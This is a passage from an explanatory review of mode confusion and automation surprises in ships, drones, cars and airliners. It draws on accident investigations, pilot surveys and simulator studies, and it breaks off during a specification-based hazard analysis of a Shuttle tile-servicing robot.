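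The first transfer changed the ship's course even though nobody had ordered a turn. The helmsman had been holding the rudder one to four degrees to the right against a current, and the transfer centred the rudder, which let the ship swing left. The crew had also uncoupled the throttles by accident, so pulling one back slowed only one propeller. The other continued at its old speed for 68 seconds and pushed the ship further left.

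Aft steering may have caused a similar problem. According to the US Naval Safety Command, its controls were already set to 33 degrees left when it took over, and the sailor there did not know this. That would mean two transfers of control moved the rudder without anyone intending it. Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau describes the same movement as a deliberate test of the steering, which would mean a sailor with little view of the traffic carried out a normal check at a dangerous moment.

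The evidence for what this crew believed is much better than for most of the aircraft accidents. The helmsman said at the time that he had lost steering, and the rest of the bridge team acted on his report. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) concluded that steering had been available throughout. The mistake also led the crew to turn to an emergency station, which is sensible if the steering has failed, when the helmsman could have taken control back at the wheel. The Diplomat notes that nobody on the bridge realised this.

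It is less clear who made the first transfer. According to Soule, both the lee helmsman and the petty officer supervising him said they had been trying to transfer only the throttles. The lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console. The NTSB found that the design of the touch screens "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision" (quoted by gCaptain).

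The NTSB nevertheless found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor because this had removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. The NTSB recommended that such destroyers use computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, and that the Navy write procedures for transferring control between all bridge stations.

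Other factors besides confusion about the steering contributed to the collision. The destroyer was overtaking the tanker at a distance of less than 0.3 nautical miles in one of the world's busiest waterways, which left little time to correct a mistake. Neither ship sounded a warning. The tanker's crew saw the destroyer turn and assumed it would pass safely ahead.

### A lever with two jobs

Control also passed between two consoles before a Predator B, a remotely piloted aircraft, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. US Customs and Border Protection was flying it along the Mexican border. Nobody was injured. The NTSB found that the transfer of control had shut off the engine's fuel.

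The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one while a second person operated the camera from the other. Each console had a condition lever, whose function depended on what the console was controlling:

| Lever position | At the console flying the aircraft | At the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open | Opens the camera's iris |
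| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Locks the iris |
| Back | Propeller blades turned edge-on to the airflow | Closes the iris |

The lever's middle position was a normal setting when it controlled the camera, but it closed the fuel valve when it controlled the engine. A checklist required the pilot to match the second console's levers to those on his own before moving control there. His console locked up during the flight, and he switched without matching them. The second console's lever was in the middle position, so the fuel valve closed as soon as that console took control.

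The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He cut the data link because the aircraft was programmed to climb and fly a set course if it lost contact, until the link returned. This was a reasonable way to gain time, but the aircraft could not climb without engine power. It descended out of radio range and crashed.

The pilot knew which console had control. He was right about the supervisory mode but wrong about the operating state of the engine, like the groundskeeper who drove off with the paint valve on. The transfer changed what the lever's existing position meant, and he had not moved the lever wrongly.

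The NTSB attributed the crash to the pilot's failure to follow the checklist and to the absence of an instructor from the ground station. The pilot had about 27 hours on this type of aircraft and was supposed to fly only under supervision. Contributing factors included repeated, unresolved console lockups. A checklist is a weak safeguard here because a pilot needs it most when his screen has just frozen. The software could have blocked the transfer until the levers matched, or kept the fuel valve open until the pilot moved the new lever on purpose. A similar rule for the rudder would have helped the *McCain*.

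### An engine cut after the landing had ended

The British Army drone *Watchkeeper* WK050 crashed in Wales on 13 June 2018 after its automation changed mode by itself. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues reconstructed the crew's decisions from the official accident report, with help from four experts.

The drone landed itself while two pilots supervised from a ground station. If its software did not detect ground contact within a certain period, the drone would abandon the landing and climb away for another attempt. On this landing, the wheels touched the runway but the software did not detect it, so the drone began to climb. It had also drifted to the right, and the pilots' video showed grass below.

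The crew thought the drone had landed and was rolling across the grass. Air traffic control had reported the touchdown, and drones had drifted off the centreline at this airfield before. The first pilot pressed the button to abort the landing either two or four seconds after the software had aborted it (Lynch and colleagues give both figures). The drone did not respond. Two seconds later he cut the engine, and the drone fell from about 40 feet, glided across a road and hit a tree.

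Lynch and colleagues call this a mode error. The description fits, because stopping the engine is sensible when a drone is careering over grass but not when it is in the air. The pilots' main display showed the altitude, the rate of climb and an alert that the software had abandoned the landing, but the alert was inconspicuous and made no sound. The video was more compelling, although the camera pointed backwards to protect its lens and had not been designed as a landing aid.

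The abort command may have made matters worse. The software was already carrying out the same manoeuvre, so the pilot's command changed nothing, and a machine that does not react to a command can seem out of control. A message that the landing was already over might have stopped him from taking the next step. However, this is an inference from the timing, and the reconstruction relies on the accident report and expert judgement, with no new interviews with the pilots.

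The pilots had about six seconds to find out what the automation was doing. If the crew had done nothing, the drone would probably have climbed away safely. In most of the aircraft accidents, the crew intervened too late. Here the intervention caused the crash, so advice to watch the automation more closely and take over sooner would not have been enough.

### Drivers who knew the car was steering

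In the best-known investigations of car crashes under driver assistance, the driver probably knew which mode the car was in. Mode confusion might seem especially likely in such crashes, since millions of people use these systems with little training.

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove under a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that Autopilot, which combines automatic steering with cruise control, had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. The car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, so he presumably knew that it was steering. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation.

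Another Tesla steered into a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 while its driver was probably playing a game on his phone. He had told his family that the car tended to veer towards that barrier. He therefore knew the mode and had some idea of its weakness, but still did not watch the road. Mode confusion is a poor explanation for either crash, because both drivers already knew which mode was active and a better display of it would have given them no new information.

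Some drivers know the mode but misunderstand what the car can do in it. The Williston driver may have thought that Autopilot would see a crossing lorry. According to Lynch and colleagues, an earlier analysis of that crash showed how misjudging a system's reliability can contribute to a fatal accident. This is mode confusion only in the broad sense. The distinction matters because a driver who overestimates the system needs a better account of its limits, while one who has stopped watching may need a camera that monitors his eyes.

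### Drivers who may have thought it was still on

The best official evidence of mode confusion in cars comes from a large set of crashes. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that had covered 956 reported crashes. It set aside about half of them, for example because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

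- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering.

In the last group of cars, turning the wheel firmly enough cancelled the automatic steering but could leave the cruise control on. The car then held its speed while nobody steered. A driver could cancel the steering unintentionally by resting a hand on the wheel or slightly correcting the car's position. A nudge on the Eastern Air Lines TriStar's control column had a similar effect.

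The car gave a signal when the steering disengaged, so some of these drivers may have noticed the change and reacted too slowly. NHTSA classified the crashes by what the drivers did to the controls, without establishing what each driver believed. The figure of 111 is therefore closer to an upper limit for this kind of mode confusion among the 467 crashes than to a count of proven cases. NHTSA and Tesla still treated the problem as real. Tesla's notice for its December 2023 recall of about two million cars listed drivers who "fail to recognize when the feature is canceled or not engaged" among the risks.

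A crash in Key Largo, Florida, shows how hard it can be to separate mode confusion from inattention. In 2019 a driver using Autopilot dropped his phone and had his foot on the accelerator while he reached for it. Pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control's braking, but the automatic steering stayed on. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing one person beside it and seriously injuring another. The driver later testified that he had expected the car to brake for obstacles, so he seems to have been wrong about which functions were still working, as well as inattentive. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver, but juries decide liability and do not analyse mode displays as accident investigators would.

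To separate mode confusion from inattention, an investigator has to establish which mode was active and which mode the driver thought was active. Cars record the active mode quite well, but evidence of what the driver thought usually comes from an interview, which is imperfect evidence, as it was with the Asiana pilot. Behaviour just before the crash can help. A driver who lets go of the wheel seconds after the automated steering has disengaged probably thinks it is still on, whereas one who has ignored the road for several minutes with the steering engaged is inattentive.

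### Few accidents with a real planner

Very few recorded accidents involve a deliberative planner, one that revises its plan as events unfold. The *Royal Majesty* followed a track that its navigator had programmed. *Watchkeeper*'s second landing attempt and the Predator's response to a lost link were fixed procedures. On the *McCain*, people gave all the commands. These accidents show what can go wrong when control is transferred, but not how people misunderstand a machine that makes its own plans.

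In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software planned the car's path, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over when needed. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly changed its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. To avoid false alarms, Uber had set it not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the operator instead. The operator, however, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the car and the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety procedures. She knew that the software was driving, so this was a failure of supervision rather than mode confusion.

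In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The planner's process model was badly wrong, but no human operator was sharing control at the time.

In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a Chinese expressway, killing three people. According to Xiaomi, the car was using a function that follows a route and changes lanes by itself. It warned of an obstacle, the driver took over, and the car hit a concrete barrier a few seconds later. This account suggests that the driver knew the car was under manual control but had too little time to avoid the barrier. However, Xiaomi had an interest in how people understood the crash.

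Uncrewed boats may provide a clearer case. In August 2025 Reuters reported on two accidents during US Navy tests off California. In one, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it. In the other, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, whose captain was thrown into the water. Reuters' source blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. A crew towing a boat presumably believes that boat will not drive itself, so the second accident could have involved a false belief about who was in command, though a press report from an unnamed source can't establish that.

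None of these cases is a confirmed example of an operator who misjudged the mode of a machine with its own planner. Such machines are still uncommon, and many work where a mistake wastes time or money but injures nobody, such as a mobile robot repainting a line or blocking a warehouse aisle after a bad handover. These mistakes may never lead to a public investigation, so the small number of recorded accidents is weak evidence of how often mode confusion occurs.

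## Surveys, incident reports and simulator studies

Accident investigators rarely learn about flights on which a crew misread a mode but no accident followed. To study such errors, researchers have surveyed pilots, read pilots' incident reports, and watched crews in simulators. Nearly all of this work concerns airliners. Most of it counts automation surprises of every kind, so its figures are not direct counts of mode confusion.

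### Asking pilots

In the late 1980s Earl Wiener asked Boeing 757 pilots whether they agreed with two statements. About 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them. About 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods put the same statements to pilots of the Boeing 737-300. They sent their questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied.

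About two thirds of these pilots said the automation still surprised them, and 45% said there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods describe this as essentially the same result as Wiener's, although 45% is more than double the share he found for not understanding modes and features. Some of the 737 pilots were newer to their aircraft, which may explain part of the gap. Of the pilots who had already flown another glass-cockpit aircraft, 11% said there were modes they did not understand, compared with 54% of the rest, but only 19 pilots had that experience.

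Sarter and Woods also asked pilots to describe actual surprises, and these descriptions are more informative than the ratings. The largest number concerned vertical navigation, in which the flight management system calculates a climb or descent and then flies it. Twenty-five reports came from pilots who could not picture the path the system had calculated. Nine described an aircraft that did not start down when it reached the planned point. In one, air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and they had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. The pilots knew that vertical navigation was active and expected it to start the descent, but the aircraft flew past the point where the descent should have begun, and its speed dropped from 280 to 190 knots before they worked out why.

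Another 28 reports described mode changes that no pilot had commanded. Most often, the system had left vertical speed mode by itself because the selected rate of climb or descent was pushing the airspeed out of range. These are indirect mode changes, and pilots said the displays made them hard to follow. In 54 reports, the computer kept rejecting entries typed in the format of another software version, because the airline was using three slightly different versions. The rejections contributed to some altitude violations, but they aren't mode confusion.

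Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a problem to report may have been more likely to reply. The survey is therefore a better guide to which problems occur than to how many pilots have them.

The most direct attempt to measure how often automation surprises pilots is *Automation surprise* (De Boer and Hurts, 2017), a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. It estimated that each pilot had about three automation surprises a year, and one serious enough to report every one to three years. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes, and on duty periods of more than eight hours.

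*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) gives more detail from the same questionnaire, in which pilots recalled the last time they had wondered aloud what the automation was doing or how it had ended up in its current mode. Only the second of these questions is about modes. One pilot described entering a new approach when already on the approach, which can make the aircraft turn back towards the starting point. He knew why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. The figure of three a year includes his experience, although he was not confused about the mode, and excludes cases in which a pilot was wrong about the mode and never found out.

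### Reports to NASA

Pilots in the United States can voluntarily report incidents to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) searched the system's airline reports from 2012 and found 558 that mentioned the automation. Of these, 234 described a surprise.

They put only 10 of the 234 reports under "unexpected mode change". This is probably too low as a count of mode confusions, because they classified each report by what had surprised the crew. In 149 cases, this was the aircraft itself, whose speed or position had already changed substantially before the crew noticed anything. Some of the 48 aircraft that strayed from their vertical path may have done so because they were in a different mode than the crew thought. The full 234 is certainly too high a count, since it includes failed components and blank displays.

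The reports are more useful for showing when surprises happen. More than half of the reported surprises occurred during arrival and approach, and only 13% during cruise. Trippe and Mauro suggest that controllers make more demands on crews near the airport, so pilots use the automation more heavily and discover latent problems from earlier in the flight. Pilots may also make more mistakes while changing modes and reprogramming the route.

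Trippe and Mauro could identify what had set off the surprise in 213 cases. In 140 of them, a pilot had made a mistake operating the automation. But in 73 of these 140, the pilot was trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control, and in about another fifth, the crew was dealing with an equipment problem. Typically, the controller changes the route, the pilot makes an error entering the change, and the aircraft later turns the wrong way. Someone who counted only the last human action would classify all of these cases as pilot error.

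Two reports that Rosenkrans (2008) describes in *Autoflight Audit* are much clearer examples of mode confusion, because both crews believed the autoflight system was still in a mode it had left. In December 2007 a Boeing 737 was turning to a heading its crew had selected when it flew through another aircraft's wake. The autoflight system switched from heading mode to one that did not steer to the selected heading, and neither pilot noticed. The aircraft turned about 70 degrees too far before a controller corrected them. Earlier that year, the first officer of a DC-9 cleaned the autopilot's control panel with a wet wipe and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold. The aircraft started to climb so gently that the crew did not notice until the altitude alert went off.

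In both cases, something other than the pilots' monitoring caught the error. This may be common in incident reports partly because pilots have a good reason to file one when a controller has caught them off course. Sarter and Woods point out that the reports cover only incidents severe enough to threaten safety. The NASA analysis *Altitude deviations*, which examines ten reports of errors in changing altitude, treats the pilots and their equipment as a system that can detect and correct its own mistakes. Incident reports mostly cover the occasions when the system did not correct a mistake in time, so they can't show how often it does.

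The Federal Aviation Administration has reviewed the whole subject twice. Its human factors team published a report on crews and modern flight decks in 1996. A joint government and industry group, formed in 2006, examined more recent incident data and published updated recommendations in 2013. According to Rosenkrans, the group said during its work that airlines and manufacturers had made major improvements over the previous decade, but that crews were still having trouble with the automation. The two reviews are strong evidence because they combined many sources, but combining voluntary pilot reports does not remove the bias in them.

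### Why nobody has a rate per flight

De Boer and Dekker report that the median pilot in the Dutch survey made 28 flights a month, or about 336 a year, so three surprises a year would be about one for every 110 flights. This estimate depends on how well pilots remember minor events from months ago, and the volunteers may have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues. If the same event surprised both pilots on a flight, it would count twice. Most importantly, the estimate includes only surprises that pilots noticed, and nobody knows what share of them involved a false belief about the mode.

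The NASA reports have the opposite problem. The number of flights US airlines made in 2012 is published, but the fraction of surprises their pilots reported is unknown. If pilots report one surprise in ten, the true number is ten times the count, and if they report one in a thousand, it is a thousand times. The French investigators of the Strasbourg accident had the same problem with their estimate for A320 crews.

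To measure how often mode confusion occurs, researchers would have to interrupt pilots at random moments on ordinary flights, ask them which modes were active, and compare their answers with the aircraft's record. None of these studies did this, and airlines would have good reasons to refuse. In a simulator, researchers can at least choose when to ask.

### A simulated flight to San Francisco

After their survey, Sarter and Woods designed a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the problems pilots had reported. Twenty pilots flew it, one at a time, in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, with an average of about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were about to finish their training for it. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. An observer recorded what the pilots did and introduced failures. During quiet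 periods, the researchers asked the pilots what they expected the system to do next.

Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The results were very different when the scenario required them to know how a mode worked in an unusual situation:

| What the pilot had to do or explain | Fully correct, out of 20 |
|---|---|
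| Abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict the two main autothrottle indications during takeoff | 5 |
| State the height at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave approach mode close to the runway | 3 |
| Explain how the system holds its speed in a "path" descent | 9 |
| Explain how it does so in a "speed" descent | 8 |

A pilot who abandons a takeoff below 64 knots has to disconnect the autothrottle. Otherwise, when the pilot pulls the thrust levers back, it will move them forward again towards takeoff power. Above 64 knots, the mode changes and the levers stay where the pilot puts them. When describing the procedure, sixteen pilots left out disconnecting the autothrottle, and three of them realised the omission when the researchers asked about it. Four pilots included the step, but one of them did not know why it was necessary. In a real takeoff,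 some pilots might have felt the levers moving and held them back, as two said they would. Sarter and Woods doubt that pilots who did not expect the movement would react in time.

The pilots also made errors while flying. Seven of the 20 entered a new target, such as an altitude or a route, but forgot at least once to activate the mode that would follow it. These are probably the clearest cases of mode confusion in the experiment, because the pilots presumably thought the aircraft was following the new target while it was still in the old mode. Five of the six trainees made this error, nine times in total, and two of the 14 experienced pilots made it once each. Most of the omissions involved modes whose buttons were on a different panel from the keyboard used to type the target.

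Experience helped less with another problem. In approach mode, the aircraft would not descend until the pilot selected a lower altitude on the control panel. Three of the six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots forgot to do this and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level.

Near the end of the flight, Sarter and Woods switched off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The corresponding symbols vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong. Sarter and Woods did not time these delays precisely. They report the pilots' answers to questions about the failure only as percentages, which fit a group of 13 better than a group of 20, so some pilots may not have faced this part of the test.

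The researchers chose situations they expected to be difficult, so the high error rates are not estimates of what happens on an ordinary flight. The pilots were also volunteers from one airline, and they flew with an instructor who did not correct them as a colleague might have. However, the researchers had told them not to hurry, and crews on a real approach often have to.

In interviews afterwards, some pilots were surprised by their own mistakes. One said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can't report gaps in their knowledge that they don't know about, so surveys probably underestimate how many pilots misunderstand their automation.

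A much larger study supports the same conclusion. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which the automation had done something unexpected. Depending on the event, between 19% and 86% of the pilots gave a complete and correct explanation. They did worse as the automation became more complex. Pilots with more flying or automation experience did no better than the others.

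### Changes that nobody notices

A pilot can know how every mode works and still miss a change from one mode to another. Pilots cannot report changes they missed, so researchers have to measure what pilots do or notice during a flight to find out how often this happens.

In an experiment involving Everett Palmer of NASA, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The missions produced five altitude deviations, according to Rushby (2002) in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. In one, the captain adjusted the rate of climb just after the autopilot had begun to level off, which cancelled the levelling and took the aircraft about 500 feet too high. If each crew flew one mission, there was about one deviation for every nine hours of flying. That rate is far too high to be typical of airline flying, but the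 simulators recorded altitude deviations whether or not the crew noticed or chose to report them.

In a 1995 simulator experiment that Rosenkrans mentions, researchers made the automation change its vertical mode without a command from the pilot. The displays announced each change in the normal way, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path. The experiment shows that a normal announcement is a weak safeguard against a change that the pilot has no reason to expect. It didn't measure how often such changes would mislead crews on airline flights, where pilots expect many automatic changes, such as levelling off at a selected altitude.

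Boeing researchers reported in 2004 that a typical airliner had about 25 modes for thrust, direction and height, and that a green box appeared briefly around each newly active one. In Boeing's research, pilots failed to detect 30 to 40% of these highlighted changes. The box presumably helps, but the figure doesn't show how much because there is no comparison with a display that had no box.

Pilots might miss a change because they did not look at the display or because they looked and did not take it in. A 2007 study by Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used pilots' eye movements and behaviour to investigate how they monitor automated flight decks. De Boer and Dekker cite it among several studies that found pilots "looking but not seeing". This description fits the pilots in the San Francisco simulation who faced the failed landing guidance for minutes, but not the robot operators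 who ignored a low-battery warning, because they never looked at the battery display.

The difference matters for design because a flashing box or a sound may draw the pilot's eye to a display, but it won't help much if the pilot doesn't understand what the short code there means for the next minute of flight. The San Francisco simulation had the further disadvantage that pilots had to notice that symbols were missing.

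### Where the methods agree and where they part

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded from their own and others' studies that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The later evidence fits this well. The 737 that left heading mode in another aircraft's wake did so without an immediate command and gave weak feedback, and the pilots in the study by Mauro and colleagues had many gaps in their knowledge.

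Time pressure makes all of this worse. Woods and Sarter argue that working with an automated system takes the most effort when the crew has the least to spare, because unusual situations require more monitoring, communication and reprogramming. This would explain why so many of the surprises in the NASA reports happened near airports.

Researchers using different methods have also found that crews usually learn about a problem from the aircraft's behaviour and not from the mode display. Woods and Sarter had reached this conclusion by 1998. In 64% of the reported cases that Trippe and Mauro analysed, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed the problem. By then the crew may have little time to recover.

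The Dutch survey and the NASA reports differ on who discovers the problem. In the survey, 89% of pilots said they had noticed their last surprise themselves, 7% credited an alert, 5% a colleague and none a controller. In the NASA reports, controllers noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same time in 20% of all cases, and in 69% of those where the aircraft had left its course. The cases were collected in different ways, which probably explains much of the difference and means that neither set of percentages applies to surprises in general. The survey asked pilots to recall a moment when they had been astonished, whereas the NASA files contain many events that became incidents because the crew had not noticed the problem in time.

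Experienced pilots report fewer surprises, and those in the San Francisco simulation were much less likely to forget to activate a mode. But Mauro and colleagues found that experience did not help pilots explain what the automation had done. One likely reason for this difference is that pilots learn to avoid what they don't understand. Sarter and Woods found that pilots tend to rely on a few familiar methods and switch to simpler modes when things get complicated. Pilots who do this will not understand the automation any better, but they will have fewer surprises until they face a situation that the familiar methods do not cover.

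The newly trained pilots' choice of automation varied with the task, so Sarter and Woods overstate the pattern when they say these pilots tended to choose the highest level whatever the situation. Five of the six trainees chose it when they had to follow a radio beacon's signal outbound at low altitude. But all six chose the simpler mode when they had to climb at a restricted speed, and five chose it for an unplanned descent at high altitude. The experienced pilots also varied their methods, and most used the computer only at high altitude, where they had time to program it.

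### Are surprised pilots too trusting?

De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare two theories of automation surprise. In the first, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, people trust the automation too much and stop checking it carefully. In the second, by Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field, people interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation, and are surprised when what they see differs too much from that understanding to explain away. The first theory suggests making operators less complacent, while the second suggests helping them make sense of the system through better design and training.

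De Boer and Dekker expected a surprise to reduce trust considerably if the first theory was right, but 59% of the pilots said their trust had not changed. The pilots also rarely blamed complacency. Only 12% named too much trust as a cause of their last surprise, and 8% named a lack of situational awareness. More pilots named a wrong input (24%) or a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems (19%). De Boer and Dekker conclude that the survey supports the second theory.

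The evidence is weaker than it looks because by far the most common answer, given by 63% of the pilots, was a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker count this answer as a sign that the pilots did not understand the system, since aircraft systems are very reliable. That must be true of some of these pilots. But in the NASA reports, the autoflight system or another technical system had apparently set off 24% of the surprises whose source Trippe and Mauro could identify. Without maintenance records, nobody can tell how many of the Dutch pilots experienced a fault and how many misunderstood the system.

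De Boer and Dekker also treat the 89% of pilots who discovered the surprise themselves as support for the second theory. But a survey of remembered surprises leaves out anyone who trusted the automation so completely that they never noticed the problem, and complacent people are unlikely to describe themselves that way. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that self-reports have limits but still consider the second theory a good fit. The survey gives some reason to doubt that excessive trust is the usual explanation, but it can't rule out that explanation for the most dangerous cases, in which nobody is surprised until it is too late.

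### Better training or a different design?

The case for training starts with the many gaps in pilots' knowledge. Before their simulator experiment, Sarter and Woods watched ten crews in 15 sessions of training for the 737-300. The crews learned the basics within the first few sessions, but in the last ones many still had trouble with new or complex situations because they had learned "recipes" for particular tasks without learning how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle did during a normal takeoff but be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

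Trippe and Mauro think the recipes leave out four things a pilot needs to know about each mode: what it controls, where it gets its information about the aircraft, where it gets its targets, and what it does when it reaches them. This short list would have covered several of the surprises in the reports. For example, the crew whose aircraft flew past its descent point did not realise that the old cruise altitude was still in the computer and would hold up the descent.

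Training managers told Woods and Sarter why pilots do not learn all this. One complained that manufacturers were building a system "that takes more time than we have for training people". Another said that pilots learned a set of basic modes in training and picked up the rest in service. Learning in service works badly for rare events, because a pilot could fly for years without having to abandon a takeoff below 64 knots. Woods and Sarter add that when airlines improve their training, competition pushes them to use the gains to shorten it rather than to produce more skilled pilots.

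None of these studies compared pilots who had received better training with similar pilots who had not, so the size of the benefit from better training is unknown. The indirect evidence is mixed. In the 737 survey, pilots with prior experience of glass cockpits reported much less confusion. Mauro and colleagues found no link between how pilots had learned about the automation and how well they could explain it. The 2013 review for the Federal Aviation Administration accepted that airlines could improve their training, but said of errors with flight management systems that it had "not been possible to mitigate them completely through training".

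Supporters of redesign can argue that even a trained pilot has to notice a mode change. Trippe and Mauro want displays that show what the aircraft is about to do, because most cockpits did not clearly show the programmed path and where it would lead. Rosenkrans describes an interface that Boeing designed from scratch. It has seven modes instead of about 25, and its labels, such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN", describe what the aircraft is doing. It also shows pilots a preview of each new target they enter. Having fewer modes could plausibly help, because pilots have fewer rules to learn and fewer changes to miss, but Rosenkrans gives no figures on whether they made fewer errors with the interface.

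The best measurement of a display's effect comes from outside aviation, in the experiment with the ground robot that turned for home. When an explanation replaced the camera picture, about nine in ten operators let the robot go, up from a third, though the groups were small. A cockpit designer could not simply copy this method, because hiding something a pilot is using to fly could itself cause an accident.

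Besides changes to pilot training or the cockpit, another remedy is to improve arrival and approach procedures, which Trippe and Mauro suggest would reduce the number of late changes by controllers. Of the 213 surprises they could trace to a source, 73 began when a pilot tried to follow an instruction from air traffic control. If better procedures eliminated half of these instructions, they might prevent about a sixth of the surprises in this sample. The rest of the late changes would probably remain, since controllers have to respond to weather and traffic.

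These results make a stronger case against relying on training alone than for any particular redesign. Training looks most useful for rules that pilots use often and can practise. It works poorly for changes they do not see and rules that matter once in a career. Instead of teaching every pilot about the 64-knot limit, for example, a designer could make the autothrottle disconnect whenever someone pulls the levers back during takeoff, so that nobody has to remember the limit in an emergency. But the designer would have to ensure that an accidental tug on the levers did not silently disconnect it, or the redesign would repeat the mistake that let a nudge on the control column release altitude hold over the Everglades.

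## Writing the modes into a specification: a shuttle tile robot

A redesign like the self-disconnecting autothrottle can remove one mode error and add another, depending on the exact condition for each mode change. Engineers can settle these conditions in a specification before writing the software. The Tessellator, a robot for servicing the heat-resistant tiles on the underside of the Space Shuttle, is a useful example because it took commands from both a planner and a person.

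The Shuttle's underside had about 17,000 tiles. They were 95% air and soaked up water, so after each mission workers in protective clothing injected a toxic waterproofing chemical into every one. *Mobile Robot System for Ground Servicing Operations on the Space Shuttle* (Schempf, Dowling and Blackwell, 1992) described a robot, then under construction at Carnegie Mellon University, that would inject and inspect the tiles. Its positioning software, MAPS, controlled the wheeled base and followed either a route from the planner or a person's joystick commands.

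Two MIT studies used the robot as an example. *An Intent Specifications Model for a Robotic Software Control System* (Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson, 2001) gives part of a specification for MAPS, based on a design the researchers modified to make it more interesting to study. *An Approach to Design for Safety in Complex Systems* (Dulac and Leveson, 2004) analyses one of the robot's hazards, using a preliminary design based on the same idea. Neither study describes the machine as Carnegie Mellon built it. The papers show how to derive mode rules, but not how well such rules worked in a hangar.

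### A robot that could tip over

Dulac and Leveson used an early form of STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis that works back from a loss to the unsafe commands that could cause it. They listed seven hazards, including fire and contact between people and the chemical, and analyzed in detail the hazard of the robot's base becoming unstable.

The robot had to reach tiles up to 4 metres above the floor, but the crowded hangar limited its base to 2.5 metres long and 1.1 metres wide. With that base, the robot could tip sideways but not forwards or backwards. Dulac and Leveson chose stabilizer legs that extend to the sides when the arm is in use. A very heavy base would also have prevented tipping, but workers had to be able to push the robot out of the way in an emergency, and a heavy robot would do more damage if it hit something.

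The legs help only if they move in the right order, which gives two safety constraints. The arm may move only while the legs are fully extended, and the legs must not retract until the arm is fully stowed. The next step is to list the ways the controller could break these constraints:

- It enables the arm and never extends the legs.
- It retracts the legs while the arm is out.
- It extends the legs too late or retracts them too early.
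- It enables the arm before the legs have finished extending.

The analyst then asks why a controller would do any of these things. Its logic may be flawed, its process model may be wrong, or it may share control with someone whose commands conflict with its own.

In one of Dulac and Leveson's scenarios, the robot is servicing tiles on the planner's orders with its arm extended when the human operator inadvertently sends a command to retract the legs. The operator needs some power to intervene, because her job includes handling unexpected situations. Dulac and Leveson therefore proposed that, while the planner is in charge, the controller must ignore everything the operator does except an emergency stop and an explicit command to switch to manual operation.

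Another scenario begins with an emergency shutdown during tile work. Workers retract the legs by hand to push the robot aside. When someone restarts it, the controller may still record the legs as extended and let the arm move. The need to push the robot aside had already ruled out a heavy base, and here it also makes the legs ineffective.

A similar error can occur without a restart. If an object blocks a leg, the controller may record the leg as extended because it has switched on the motor. In both cases, the controller's process model contains where the legs should be instead of where they are.

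The rule about ignoring the operator is broader than this hazard requires. If the controller never retracts the legs while the arm is out, as the second constraint requires, the mistaken command has no effect in any mode. This narrower rule also covers a case the broad one misses, in which the operator switches to manual operation and then retracts the legs with the arm still extended. The broad rule, however, also covers commands that nobody has analysed yet.

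### Two supervisory modes and four control modes

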